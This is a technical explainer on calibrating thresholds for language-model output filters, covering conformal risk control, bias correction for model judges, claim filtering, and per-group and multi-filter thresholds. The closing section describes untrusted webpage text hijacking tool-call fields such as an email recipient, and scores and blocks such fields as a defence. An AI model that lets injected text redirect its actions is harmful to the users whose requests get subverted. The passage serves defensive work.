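A filter on single outputs allows a smaller saving of the same kind. People can read the 50 outputs in order of score, starting from the lowest, and stop once the threshold is settled. Conformal risk control with a 10% limit on all outputs needs only the fifth-lowest violation, which the reader reaches after 42 outputs. The high-probability threshold needs only the second-lowest, which the reader reaches after 29. The calculation still uses n = 50, because the unread outputs can't change the threshold. However, readers know the scores are rising,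 which could affect their judgement.

### Model judges as labellers

A language model can label thousands of outputs cheaply, but its raw count of violations is biased. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that recognises 90% of correct responses and 70% of incorrect ones. This judge flags 13% of outputs when 5% are violations (0.7 × 5% + 0.1 × 95%), but only 40% when half are.

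The remedy is the same as for human error. People label a sample that the judge has also labelled, which gives estimates of how often the judge catches violations and how often it flags acceptable outputs. Then

true rate = (flagged rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate).

In the example, (13 − 10)/(70 − 10) recovers the true 5%. The formula assumes that the judge's two error rates are the same on the labelled sample as on the outputs of interest. It doesn't assume that violations are equally common in both, so it can still be used if a team has deliberately collected extra violations to label.

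This correction can need more human labels than it replaces. Suppose people label the 50 outputs of the running example and this judge then labels an unlimited number of others. The corrected estimate of the violation rate has a standard error of about 8.0 percentage points, compared with 5.7 points for the rate counted from the 50 human labels alone. The corrected estimate is less precise because ten violations are too few to measure the judge's catch rate well, and dividing by 0.6 magnifies the error.

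Choi and colleagues found that this is common. They had eight models judge one another's answers, which made 56 pairs, and calculated how many human labels each pair would need. Only six pairs needed fewer labels than a direct random audit on MMLU-Pro, a set of text questions, and none did on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. The calculation favoured the judges because it assumed free, unlimited judgements and an ideal mix of right and wrong answers for calibration.

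An accurate judge model does not necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro, but using it as a judge would take four times as many human labels as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 answers about 80% of those questions correctly, so a judge that approved everything would be almost as accurate. The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, would need about 31% fewer labels than a direct audit. These were multiple-choice questions with known answers, and judges may do better or worse on open-ended text.

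Sudjianto and colleagues warn that a judge may share misconceptions with the model it assesses. It may also share them with the scorer. If so, it would miss a larger share of the low-scoring violations, which the filter releases, than of violations in general. A correction based on the judge's overall catch rate would then make the filter look safer than it is.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contrasts this kind of correction with **prediction-powered inference**, which doesn't estimate the judge's catch rate or false-flag rate. It uses human labels to correct the judge's average error directly:

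estimated risk = judge's average loss on many unlabelled outputs + average of (human loss − judge's loss) on the labelled outputs.

Suppose a judge labels 2,000 new outputs, and 80 of those it labels as violations (4% of the total) score below 0.55. Among the 50 outputs with human labels, people find two such violations and the judge finds one. The judge has undercounted by 1/50, or 2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 6%. This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as people label a random sample of the same population. If the judge is good, its labels usually match the human ones, so the differences between them vary less than the human labels do, and the estimate is more precise than one from the human labels alone.

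Arawjo measures the benefit by the number of human labels that would be equally informative without a judge. If people label n of N outputs and the judge labels all N, this number is

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. The formula assumes a refined version of the method that relies less on a poor judge. The table applies it to 50 human labels among 1,000 outputs.

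| ρ² | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62 |
| 0.4 | 81 |
| 0.6 | 116 |
| 0.9 | 345 |

Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge with a ρ² below about 0.2 not worth using. He also recommends at least 30 human labels for each system being compared, and his software does not report corrected results with fewer than 15.

The judge in Lee and colleagues' example would have a ρ² of about 0.34 in the running example. With unlimited judgements, prediction-powered inference would reduce the standard error from 5.7 points to about 4.6, whereas correcting for the judge's error rates raised it to 8.0. Prediction-powered inference does better because it also uses the number of violations among the human labels, which is why it needs a representative sample. Lee and colleagues show that existing methods, unlike theirs, can become biased when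 the labelled sample and the outputs of interest have different distributions.

The correction still matters when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated comparisons between equally good systems, where a sound test should have a false positive rate of 5%. With uncorrected yes-or-no labels from a biased judge, the rate was about 37%, even at a kappa of 0.81.

Einbinder, Ringel and Romano use the method to set thresholds with a high-probability guarantee in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024). For yes-or-no losses, they sum two exact binomial bounds, one on the judge's rate among the unlabelled outputs and one on how often people find a released violation that the judge missed. They divide the permitted failure probability, δ, between the two bounds. The labelled, unlabelled and future outputs must all be independent draws from the same distribution.

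With 50 human labels, the gain is small. At λ just under 0.55, the labelled set contains two released violations, which give an upper bound of 10.3% with δ = 0.1, just over a 10% limit. Suppose the judge again finds 80 released violations among 2,000 outputs but now catches both of the labelled ones. The two bounds are then 5.1% and 4.7%, which total 9.8%, so the threshold passes and the filter can release 32 of the 40 acceptable outputs instead of 27. If the judge misses one of the two labelled violations, the total rises to 12.9%, higher than the 10.3% bound obtained without the judge.

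Einbinder and colleagues tested their methods on an image classifier that returns a set of possible labels. The machine labels were the classifier's own best guesses, which were right about 81% of the time. The target was to leave out the true label at most 15% of the time, with δ = 0.1. The method with two exact bounds did best when human labels were scarce, while a more general version did better with a few thousand. A third version relied on a large-sample approximation, and with 130 human labels it exceeded the 15% target in 18% of trials, above the allowed 10%. When they added the machine labels to the human ones without correction, the resulting sets were too small to meet the target.

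## How are thresholds calibrated for sampling answers and removing false claims?

The filter in the running example can only release or withhold an output. A language model also makes it possible to sample another answer to the same prompt or to remove only the doubtful parts of an answer. Both options need calibrated thresholds. The statistics are mostly the same as before, but a labelled example is now a prompt with several answers, or an answer with several claims.

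### Sampling until one answer is acceptable

**Conformal language modelling** returns a set of answers meant to include at least one that is acceptable. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) builds the set using three thresholds and up to 20 samples per prompt.

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its quality score is below the quality threshold. The score is the probability that the model gave to the text, adjusted for length.
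3. Discard it if its wording overlaps too much with an answer already in the set.
4. Otherwise, add it to the set and calculate a confidence score for the set as a whole.
5. Stop if that score has reached the stopping threshold or the budget has run out. If not, return to step 1.

The simplest confidence score is the number of samples so far. If samples were independent and each had the same known chance of being acceptable, say 30%, the chance that k samples all fail would be 0.7ᵏ, and sampling could stop at k = 7, where this first drops below 10%. But the chance is unknown and varies between prompts, so a fixed number wastes samples on easy prompts and takes too few on hard ones. Quach and colleagues therefore also tried the highest quality score in the set and the sum of the quality scores.

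A labelled prompt has a loss of 1 if the final set contains no acceptable answer. Quach and colleagues use Learn Then Test with the exact binomial test to bound, with high probability, the share of new prompts where this happens.

Fixed-sequence testing needs an order in which to test the candidates, and combinations of three thresholds have no obvious order from strict to loose. Quach and colleagues use some of the labelled prompts to find the combinations with the best trade-offs between failures and efficiency, and rank these from safest to riskiest. They then test them in that order on the remaining prompts. The guarantee covers every combination that passes, so they can use the same data to choose the most efficient one. They measure efficiency by both the size of the set and the number of samples taken after the first acceptable answer.

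They tried this on three tasks.

| Task | Model | Test for an acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | Image encoder with GPT-2 small | A classifier extracts the same 14 labels from it as from a radiologist's report |
| News summaries | T5-XL | Enough word overlap with a human summary |
| Trivia questions | LLaMA-13B | Exact match with a reference answer |

Over 100 random splits of each dataset with δ = 0.05, the average failure rate was often close to the target and never above it. On trivia questions, the two quality-based scores gave sets that were, averaged over the targets tested, less than half as large as those from counting. On the longer texts, counting gave sets of similar size, but stopping based on the best single answer usually wasted fewer samples. The models tested are now several generations old, so the comparison between scores is more useful than the set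 sizes.

The duplicate threshold can greatly reduce the number of answers a reader has to look through. For one news article, the first acceptable summary came on the 19th draw. By then the system had discarded 11 summaries as too similar to earlier ones, leaving eight for a reader.

The experiments used far more labels than a small team could produce. Choosing and testing the thresholds took about 4,700 X-rays, 4,400 trivia questions or 2,200 news articles, which was practical because the checks were automatic. A team that divided 50 labelled prompts in the same proportions would have 33 for the final test. With a 30% target and δ = 0.1, at most six of those 33 (18%) could fail.

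The automatic checks also affect what the guarantee means. For one X-ray, the system stopped at the third draft, which the check had accepted. Quach and colleagues point out that this draft placed scarring in the wrong lung, an error the check missed because its 14 labels don't distinguish left from right. They also prove that the guarantee still holds if the check sometimes rejects good answers but never accepts bad ones, although the sets may be larger than necessary. The proof also assumes that prompts are independent draws from one distribution, which rules out conversations where each prompt depends on the last.

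### When no sample is acceptable

More sampling can't help if the model never produces an acceptable answer. Suppose all 20 samples are wrong for 12 of the 50 labelled prompts. Every combination of thresholds then has a failure rate of at least 24% on those 50 prompts. Even if all 50 were used in the final test, a 30% target with δ = 0.1 would allow only ten failures, so every combination would fail the test and the method would return no thresholds.

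Azizi calls the share of questions with at least one matching sample "matchability". Azizi shows that matchability limits coverage, which is the share of questions whose set contains the right answer. The table gives matchability for three small open-weight models that each sampled 50 answers per question.

| Questions | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 81% | 81% | 68% |
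| PopQA | 53% | 49% | 37% |
| SimpleQA | 37% | 34% | 21% |

In all nine cases, coverage equalled the share in the table. The sets therefore contained the right answer whenever the model had sampled it, but they still missed the 90% coverage target by 9 to 69 percentage points. Using a larger model raised the share only slightly across six datasets, from 61% for Qwen3-8B to 66% for Qwen3-32B. The strongest current models might do much better on these questions, but the limit applies to any model that can only choose among its own samples.

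*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, by Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, makes any target achievable by adding a fallback label, "everything else", which stands for every answer the model hasn't produced. A set with this label always counts as containing the right answer. But users learn very little from the label, so the method tries to include it as rarely as possible.

To decide when the label is needed, the method estimates how much of the model's probability lies on answers it hasn't yet given. It uses the **Good–Turing estimate**, which is the number of answers that have appeared exactly once divided by the number of samples. If ten samples contain one answer four times, two answers twice each and two answers once each, the estimate is 2/10, or 20%. Noorani and colleagues derive a second formula for the expected reduction in this estimate from one more sample, which is twice the number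 of answers seen exactly twice, divided by the square of the number of samples. In this example, it is 4/100, or 4 percentage points. The system keeps sampling while the expected reduction is large enough.

The fallback label always has a worse conformal score than any sampled answer, so it enters the prediction sets only if too many calibration prompts lack the right answer among their samples. It is added first for the prompts with the highest estimated unseen probability.

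On school mathematics problems with a 95% target, 16% of the sets included the fallback label, compared with 70% for conformal language modelling and 61% for its variant SCOPE-Gen. All three methods used about the same number of samples on average. Neither conformal language modelling nor SCOPE-Gen has a fallback label, so Noorani and colleagues added one, and the comparison depends on how they did so. The calibration set had only 150 problems, which is closer to what a small team could label.

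Azizi got much worse results with the same idea. Over 29 combinations of model and dataset, the calibration step from Noorani and colleagues' method abstained on 85% of questions, and the right answer was missing in only 38% of those cases. The Good–Turing estimate scored just 0.55 at identifying questions with a missing answer, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. This is probably because models can be consistently wrong, and ten identical wrong answers give an estimated unseen probability of zero. Azizi's own detector, which learns from labelled examples, abstained on 46% of questions, and the right answer was missing in 57% of those cases. Its coverage was 92%, counting abstentions on questions with a missing answer as successes.

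A classifier can also estimate from the question alone whether sampling will find the answer. Azizi proves that coverage among the questions the classifier accepts is between 1 − α − ρ and 1 − ρ, where ρ is the share of accepted questions for which sampling doesn't find the answer. With α at 10% and ρ at 20%, coverage is between 70% and 80%. In the experiments, average coverage was 74% on accepted questions and 65% on all questions, so the classifier helped, but coverage stayed below 90%.

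Xu and colleagues return a single answer or "I don't know", which avoids any assumption that sampling will find the right answer. The user chooses the share of questions to answer, and the method sets a threshold on the model's uncertainty to match. The bound on correctness among answered questions is

(share of correct answers kept / share of questions answered) × overall accuracy,

with small corrections for the size of the calibration set. In the running example, answering at least 80% of questions means setting λ at the 41st lowest score, 0.66, which keeps 37 of the 40 acceptable outputs. The bound comes to 88%. However, the formula treats the observed accuracy of 40/50 as if it were the exact accuracy on future questions. If the true accuracy were 74%, about one standard error lower, the same formula would give 81%. For a small calibration set, the bound is therefore better read as an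 estimate than as a guarantee.

### Removing doubtful claims

A long answer often contains both true and false claims, so withholding all of it discards the true claims too. Quach and colleagues calibrated an extra threshold to highlight the sentences most likely to be correct. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto then developed a separate method for removing doubtful claims, called **conformal factuality**, in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). A language model splits an answer into separate claims, a scoring function assigns each claim a confidence, and the system removes those with low confidence. With probability at least 1 − α, the remaining answer contains no false claims.

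A high confidence value is a good sign, unlike a high score in the running example. Calibration reduces each labelled answer to a single number, the lowest confidence cut-off that removes all of its false claims (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024, *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*).

| Claim | Confidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | true |
| B | 0.80 | true |
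| C | 0.60 | false |
| D | 0.40 | true |

If the system keeps only claims with confidence above the cut-off, any cut-off of 0.60 or more removes claim C, and any lower one keeps it. The answer's score is therefore 0.60. In general, an answer's score is the highest confidence among its false claims. An answer with no false claims gets the lowest possible score, because every cut-off is safe for it.

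The rank argument also applies when each labelled example is a whole answer. A new answer will be free of false claims if its score is no higher than the cut-off. With 50 labelled answers and a 10% target, the rank is ⌈0.9 × 51⌉ = 46, so the cut-off is the 46th lowest score, or the fifth highest. The probability that the new answer's score exceeds the cut-off is at most 5/51, or 9.8%. This bound is the same as for released violations in the running example, and so is the spread across calibration sets.

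If the 46th lowest score is 0.82, the system keeps only claim A from the answer above, removing one false claim but also two true ones. With a 30% target, the system would use the 36th lowest score instead. If that score were 0.62, the system would also keep claim B.

Language models tend to output the same few confidence values, such as 0.8 and 0.9, so many claims are tied. Mohri and Hashimoto add a small random amount to each value so that the cut-off can fall between tied claims.

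The loss is monotone because raising the cut-off can only remove claims, which never adds a false one. Requiring every remaining claim to be true is hard to satisfy for long answers. If each claim had an independent 5% chance of being false, an answer with 20 claims would contain at least one false claim 64% of the time.

Cherian and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions. They used 2,354 labelled answers for calibration and aimed for 90% of answers to be error-free. They scored claims with Mohri and Hashimoto's frequency score, which measures how often a claim recurs when the model answers again. On average, the system kept only 24% of the claims. It removed many true claims because the score separated them poorly from false ones. More labels would hardly have helped, because the threshold was already close to the best one for that score.

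### Meeting the guarantee by saying little

A system can always satisfy the guarantee by removing every claim, because an empty answer contains no false ones. This is the main objection to conformal factuality, and Cherian and colleagues raise it themselves. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote a short paragraph when asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, and filtering it to meet the 90% guarantee removed nearly all of the text.

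Empty answers can also make an error rate look better than it is. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) filters claims about images and limits the average share of false claims per answer, counting an emptied answer as zero. If the filter empties 60 of 100 answers and a quarter of the claims in each of the other 40 are false, the average is 10%, but it is 25% among the answers that still contain claims. The paper describes its guarantee as meaning that at least 83% of retained claims are factual in expectation, but this doesn't follow if the filter empties many answers.

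The 83% comes from a correction for multiple testing. The share of false claims isn't monotone in the threshold, so Atabuzzaman and colleagues combine Hoeffding's inequality with a correction for up to 20,000 candidate thresholds. With 400 labelled images, a nominal target of 10% false claims becomes a guarantee of at most 17%. With 50 images and up to 2,500 candidates, the margin would be about 32 percentage points even if the system made no errors. Mohri and Hashimoto's all-or-nothing loss needs no such correction, so it is more practical for small calibration sets. Generalised conformal risk control is another option for the share of false claims.

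One reply to the objection is to improve the score, since filtering with a perfect score would remove only false claims. Cherian and colleagues learn a weighted combination of four scores. They adjust the weights to keep as many claims as possible after calibration, by calculating how a small change in each weight would move the calibrated cut-off. With the same 90% target, the share of claims kept rose from 24% to 39%, so the system still removed most of the claims.

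Atabuzzaman and colleagues score each claim by asking the model that generated the answer whether the image supports it, then using the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". They report that this left fewer answers empty than using an external checker did. However, GPT-5.4 supplied the labels for two of the three tasks, and a human reviewer disagreed with 14% of a sample of 372, which makes a 10% limit on false claims difficult to verify.

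Cherian and colleagues also relax the guarantee when it would remove too much of an answer. Their system keeps at least 70% of the claims in most answers and reports the probability that the result contains no false claims. For the shingles question, it kept almost the whole answer and reported a probability of 63%. Across the medical questions, the probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%.

Choosing α separately for each answer would normally invalidate the proof. Cherian and colleagues instead guarantee that the reported probabilities are accurate on average. For example, among answers with a reported probability between 70% and 80%, the share without false claims lies between 70% and 80%, averaged over possible calibration sets. The user can require the same guarantee within chosen groups, such as medical topics. Their method can also allow a fixed number of false claims per answer instead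 of none.

A reader who sees "63%" knows there is more than a one-in-three chance that the answer contains a false claim, but not which claim is false. That may be acceptable for someone who will check the answer anyway, but a nearly empty answer could be safer for a patient acting on medical advice.

### Choosing among whole answers

Removing claims can also damage the rest of the answer. A mathematical proof with a missing step may be useless even if every remaining line is true. A language model can rewrite the remaining text to read smoothly, but this may introduce new false claims. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) therefore leave each answer intact and change which answers the system is likely to return.

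1. The system samples 20 answers to a prompt. A scoring model rates its confidence in each claim, assuming that the earlier claims are correct.
2. The answer's score is the product of these confidences. For the four-claim answer above, it would be 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.40, or 0.18.
3. The system discards answers that score below a threshold, τ.
4. It then picks at random from the remaining answers and a standard "I don't know" response. This response always remains available and has a fixed starting weight, which was 10% in the experiments. The 20 answers share the other 90% equally, so each has a weight of 4.5%.

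If five answers remain and one contains a false claim, the chance of returning the false one is 4.5/(10 + 22.5), or 14%, and the chance of abstaining is 10/32.5, or 31%. If a stricter τ leaves only the false answer, the chance of returning it rises to 4.5/14.5, or 31%. An even stricter τ leaves no answers, so the system always abstains and the risk is zero.

The risk is therefore not monotone. Emmenegger and colleagues make it monotone by replacing each prompt's risk at τ with its highest risk at τ or any stricter threshold, and then apply conformal risk control. This works here because abstaining has a loss of 0, but it fails when the risk is violations as a share of released outputs. In the experiments, the change made the thresholds only slightly more cautious.

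The guarantee is marginal and applies to a system that chooses among a fixed number of samples in this way. If the system instead samples directly from the model's distribution over all high-scoring answers, the guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of samples per calibration prompt grows.

Labelling takes a lot of work because someone must judge all 20 answers to each calibration prompt. Fifty prompts would require 1,000 judgements but count as only 50 examples in the formula. Emmenegger and colleagues calibrated on 632 requests for biographies and, separately, on 450 mathematics problems, using GPT-5.4 to judge the answers.

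They compared the method with their own version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, using answers from Llama-3.3-70B. On the biographies, both methods met every target tested. On mathematics problems, the filter very often produced incomplete solutions once the target for correct answers reached 60%. The new method also gave fewer complete solutions as the target rose, because it abstained more often, but the solutions it did give were increasingly likely to be complete.

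For biographies, the answers that the new method gave were more complete and helpful than filtered ones at high targets, but the filtered biographies scored higher when the ratings included refusals. The biographies that the new method returned were also slightly less likely to be entirely correct. If the model knows little about a person, all 20 samples may contain errors, so the only safe option is to abstain. Conformal language modelling faces the same limit when no sample is acceptable.

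How the two methods compare on biographies thus depends on how much users mind a refusal. We can't determine this from the ratings, because GPT-5.4 produced them, and Emmenegger and colleagues acknowledge that real users may have different preferences.

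## What happens when several constraints or groups need their own thresholds?

Every calibration so far has used one risk limit for all outputs. A team may need separate limits on false claims and abusive language, or want the same limit to hold in each of five languages. Each requirement needs its own threshold, and 50 labels are enough to set only a few.

### How quickly 50 labels run out

Suppose released violations may make up at most 10% of all outputs, and the 50 labelled outputs are split evenly among five languages. Conformal risk control then requires (k + 1)/11 ≤ 0.1 for each language, where k is the number of released violations among its ten labelled outputs. Only k = 0 satisfies this, so each language's λ is set just below the score of its lowest-scoring violation.

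Ten labels is also only one above the minimum of nine. If the five languages are equally common and the team draws 50 outputs at random, a given language has a 31% chance of getting fewer than nine labels. If it does, the filter has to withhold every output in that language. Labelling a fixed number of random outputs from each language avoids this.

Two constraints on the same outputs can use the same labels, because labellers can judge all 50 outputs for both false claims and abuse, but the constraints have to share the risk budget. If the user wants the system to release a violation of either kind on at most 10% of outputs, each kind can have a limit of 5%. The condition (k + 1)/51 ≤ 0.05 then allows one released violation of each kind among the 50 outputs. The system releases only outputs that pass both filters, and adding a filter can't increase the violations released, so the combined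 risk is at most 2/51 + 2/51, or 7.8%.

| Arrangement | Labels per threshold | Limit per threshold | Labelled violations each threshold may release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 50 | 10% | 4 | 4 |
| Two constraints sharing the 10% | 50 | 5% | 1 | 2 |
| Five constraints sharing the 10% | 50 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Two equal groups | 25 | 10% | 1 | 2 |
| Five equal groups | 10 | 10% | 0 | 0 |

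Each threshold needs its own assumed worst-case loss. With 50 labelled examples and a limit of 0.1 on average loss, the total allowed loss is 51 × 0.1, or 5.1. With one threshold, the worst case uses 1 of that total, and with five, the worst cases use 5. Six would use 6, which is more than the total, so no thresholds could pass.

Rounding also wastes some of the budget, so an equal split isn't always best. Limits of 6% and 4% allow three released violations in total, two of one kind and one of the other, while two limits of 5% allow only one of each. The user has to choose the split before seeing the labels.

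### How an overall threshold can fail a group

In the running example, setting λ just under 0.70 releases four violations among the 50 labelled outputs and bounds the average risk at 9.8%. Suppose ten of the 50 outputs are in Spanish and include all four released violations. The filter then fails on 40% of the Spanish outputs and none of the others. The overall bound still holds because the other languages bring the average down.

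A group that makes up a fraction p of all outputs can have a risk as high as α/p without breaking an overall limit of α. For example, if a group makes up 20% of outputs and the overall limit is 10%, the group's risk can be as high as 50%. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) prove this bound in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* and show that a group can reach it if all the violations are in that group.

The single threshold was too loose for Spanish and too strict for the other languages, and separate thresholds correct this. With ten labels, the Spanish λ goes just under 0.35. The other 40 labels allow three released violations, since (3 + 1)/(40 + 1) is 9.8%, so λ for the other languages rises to just under 0.86. If half of the six acceptable Spanish outputs score below 0.35, the system still releases 37 acceptable outputs in total, but only three violations.

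However, the team has to define the groups before looking at the results. If four released violations fell at random among five groups of ten outputs each, some group would contain at least three of them 11% of the time. A team that also divided the outputs by topic, length and customer would have several more chances to find a group that looked bad by luck.

### Why no method can promise this for every prompt

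A user would ideally want the limit to hold for each prompt. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. A 95% marginal guarantee allows the predicted ranges to be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right more than 95% of the time for older patients. But each patient would reasonably want a range that is reliable for people like them.

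Without further assumptions, a method can guarantee coverage for individual inputs only if its predictions are useless. If its ranges contain the true value with probability at least 1 − α for every data distribution and almost every input, then their expected width is infinite at almost every input that has zero probability on its own. Barber and colleagues credit this theorem to Vovk and to a 2014 paper by Lei and Wasserman.

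A similar argument applies to a filter. Imagine a narrow set of prompts that makes up 0.1% of traffic. A random sample of 50 outputs contains none of them 95% of the time, and for a narrower set the chance is higher still. The labels would then look the same whether the outputs for those prompts were all acceptable or were all violations with low scores. To keep the risk at 10% in both cases, the filter would have to withhold about 90% of these outputs. Any prompt might belong to such a set, so the filter would have to do the same for every prompt. (A prompt that recurs word for word is an exception, because the team can collect nine labelled outputs for it and calibrate on those.)

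Assuming that similar inputs have similar outcomes can avoid the impossibility, but the resulting guarantees generally hold only in the limit of a large sample. Barber and colleagues propose a weaker guarantee that covers every group above a certain size, including groups nobody has specified. Lowering the overall limit achieves this, because if the risk over all outputs is at most αp, then the risk in any group that makes up at least a share p of the outputs is at most α. In the running example, keeping the risk to 10% in every group with a share of 20% or more means setting an overall limit of 2%, which puts λ just under 0.35. Protecting groups with a share as small as 10% would take an overall limit of 1% and at least 99 labels.

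This method is blunt because it applies one strict threshold to everybody. But Barber and colleagues prove that, for prediction ranges, no method with the same guarantee does essentially better. There are too many possible groups, including arbitrary collections of prompts that have nothing in common except that the filter fails on them.

### Groups chosen in advance

Guarantees remain possible for a short list of groups named in advance. The user runs the calibration once per group, a method called *Mondrian conformal prediction* that Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003. For example, if a new Spanish output is exchangeable with the labelled Spanish ones, the earlier proofs apply to the Spanish group without change. The groups must not overlap, and each new output's group must be known.

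Five named groups require at least 45 labels for a 10% limit. A strict overall threshold requires nearly the same number, 49, to protect any group with a 20% share. But naming the groups lets each have its own λ. In the running example, one violation forces the overall threshold just under 0.35, but only the language containing that violation needs a threshold that low.

Overlapping groups are harder to handle because an output might be both in Spanish and about medicine, and splitting the labels into every combination leaves even fewer in each. One valid option is to calibrate a threshold for each group and apply the strictest among the output's groups. Because the loss is monotone, a stricter λ can't increase any group's risk, but the result may be needlessly strict for outputs in several groups. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) describes a less cautious approach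 by Jung and colleagues, which gives each group an adjustment and sets an output's threshold to the sum of its groups' adjustments. The adjustments are fitted together, so a Spanish medical output helps to determine both. The paper then develops a version with tighter guarantees and fewer assumptions, and *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) extends guarantees for overlapping groups to risk control.

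Each group still needs its own labels when the adjustments are fitted jointly. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves a high-probability bound for one such method, with an allowance for error that is inversely proportional to the group's share of the data. With 50 labels and five groups that each have a 20% share, the allowance is over 900 percentage points, so the bound guarantees nothing. The paper later tightens the bound, but bounds of this type are intended for much larger datasets.

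*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) also allows groups that depend on the label, such as Spanish outputs that are violations. A limit on the share of violations missed is already a guarantee for one such group, all violations. Limiting that share to 10% in each of five languages would take nine violations per language, or 45 in total. If one output in five is a violation, the team would need to label about 225 outputs to find them.

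### MultiRisk: setting thresholds in sequence

When a system has several filters, changing one threshold affects how many outputs reach the next filter. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) handles this by putting the filters in order of priority. An output goes through them in turn, and the first score above its threshold triggers that filter's response. For example, a high unsafety score might make the system refuse to answer, and a high uncertainty score might make it add a warning.

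Each response has a cost, and each filter has a budget for its average cost. These budgets limit how much the system intervenes, not the violations it releases. Raising a filter's threshold therefore makes that filter's budget easier to meet, the reverse of the running example. It also sends more outputs to the later filters, which can push them over budget. The method sets each threshold as low as the budgets allow, to minimise the total cost of the outputs that the system returns unchanged.

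MultiRisk-Base, the simpler of the two algorithms, sets the first threshold to the lowest value that keeps the average cost on the calibration set within budget. It then fixes that threshold, sets the second in the same way, and so on. Like simple counting, this does not account for chance variation in the calibration set.

The full algorithm, MultiRisk, adds the invented worst case at each stage. This isn't enough on its own, because the first threshold depends on the calibration examples but not on the new output, so the new output is no longer exchangeable with them at the second filter. MultiRisk therefore calibrates the second threshold against a slightly higher version of the first. Suppose there are 50 examples, refusing an answer and adding a warning each count as a loss of 1, and the budgets are 0.2 and 0.1.

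1. Choose the lowest λ₁ for which (refusals + 1)/51 ≤ 0.2. This allows nine refusals, so 41 outputs pass.
2. Reduce the first budget by 1/51 and repeat. This allows eight refusals, so the new threshold, λ₁′, lets 42 outputs pass.
3. With λ₁′ in place, choose the lowest λ₂ for which (warnings + 1)/51 ≤ 0.1. This allows four warnings among the 42 outputs.
4. Use λ₁ and λ₂ in the deployed system and discard λ₁′.

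The proof uses a hypothetical first threshold calculated from all 51 outputs, including the new one. This calculation treats every output alike, and its result lies between λ₁ and λ₁′. Raising the first threshold never reduces the loss at the second filter, so a λ₂ that keeps the loss within its limit under λ₁′ also does so under λ₁. With three filters, the algorithm needs three versions of the first threshold and two of the second. The guarantee is marginal, and it requires exchangeable data, losses with known bounds, and limits that some setting of the thresholds can meet.

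Joshi and colleagues' formula reduces the budget in step 2 by less when every intervention has a minimum cost, and doesn't reduce it at all when the cost is constant, as it is here. That smaller reduction relies on an inequality that can fail, because an output that doesn't trigger the filter has zero cost. Treating the minimum cost as zero, as in the steps above and in their experiment, is safer.

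In that experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, with 500 examples for calibration and 500 for testing. Each answer received three scores. Two came from Llama Guard 3, a classifier of unsafe text, and covered different kinds of harm. The third was higher when the model assigned a lower probability to its own answer. A high score on any of the three led to a refusal, and a separate model rated how unhelpful each answer or refusal was.

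Both algorithms kept all three costs close to their budgets on average over ten random splits. The total unhelpfulness of the returned answers was also lower than with Learn Then Test, but a withheld answer adds nothing to that total, so a system can reduce it by refusing more often. Joshi and colleagues also used a rule of thumb to convert the budgets for Learn Then Test, which gives a high-probability guarantee. They took the highest cost in the calibration set as the worst case, although the theorem requires a limit that no future cost can exceed.

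The two algorithms behaved almost identically with 500 examples, but the correction mattered in a simulation with 20. Each of the simulation's two filters had a budget of 0.23, and the second had a 1% chance of a loss of 90.

| | Average cost, first filter | Average cost, second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| MultiRisk-Base | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| MultiRisk | 0.09 | 0 |

A calibration set of 20 contains no example of the rare loss 82% of the time, and MultiRisk-Base then sets the second threshold as if that loss didn't exist. MultiRisk allows for it by adding a hypothetical worst-case example, but that example alone contributes 90/21, or 4.3, to the average, so the only way to meet the budget is to turn the second filter off. That is acceptable if the filter adds an optional warning, but a team relying on it to block dangerous answers would get no protection from it.

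### Role-stratified calibration for tool calls

Rahman and colleagues apply separate thresholds to tool calls, the structured requests a language model uses to operate other software. A call to send an email has fields for the recipient, the body and any attachments. A wrong recipient can do far more damage than an odd phrase in the body, so the researchers assign each field a role, such as target (where the action goes), credential, command or content, and give each role its own limit.

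A field is a violation if text from an untrusted source, such as a webpage, changed its value against the user's wishes. A field scores higher if its value resembles the untrusted text more than it resembles the user's request. Target fields made up about 12% of all fields, so an overall limit of 1% could allow violations in about 8% of target fields. Guaranteeing 1% for targets this way would require an overall limit of 0.12%, which would mean blocking many harmless fields in other roles.

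The calibration has four steps.

1. Count the labelled fields in each role, n_r.
2. If 1/(n_r + 1) is above the role's limit, move the role into a pooled group of high-risk roles.
3. Use conformal risk control to set a threshold for each remaining role and for the pool.
4. When the system runs, allow a field if its score is at or below its group's threshold. Otherwise, restore a trusted value if there is one, or else withhold the call or refer it to a person.

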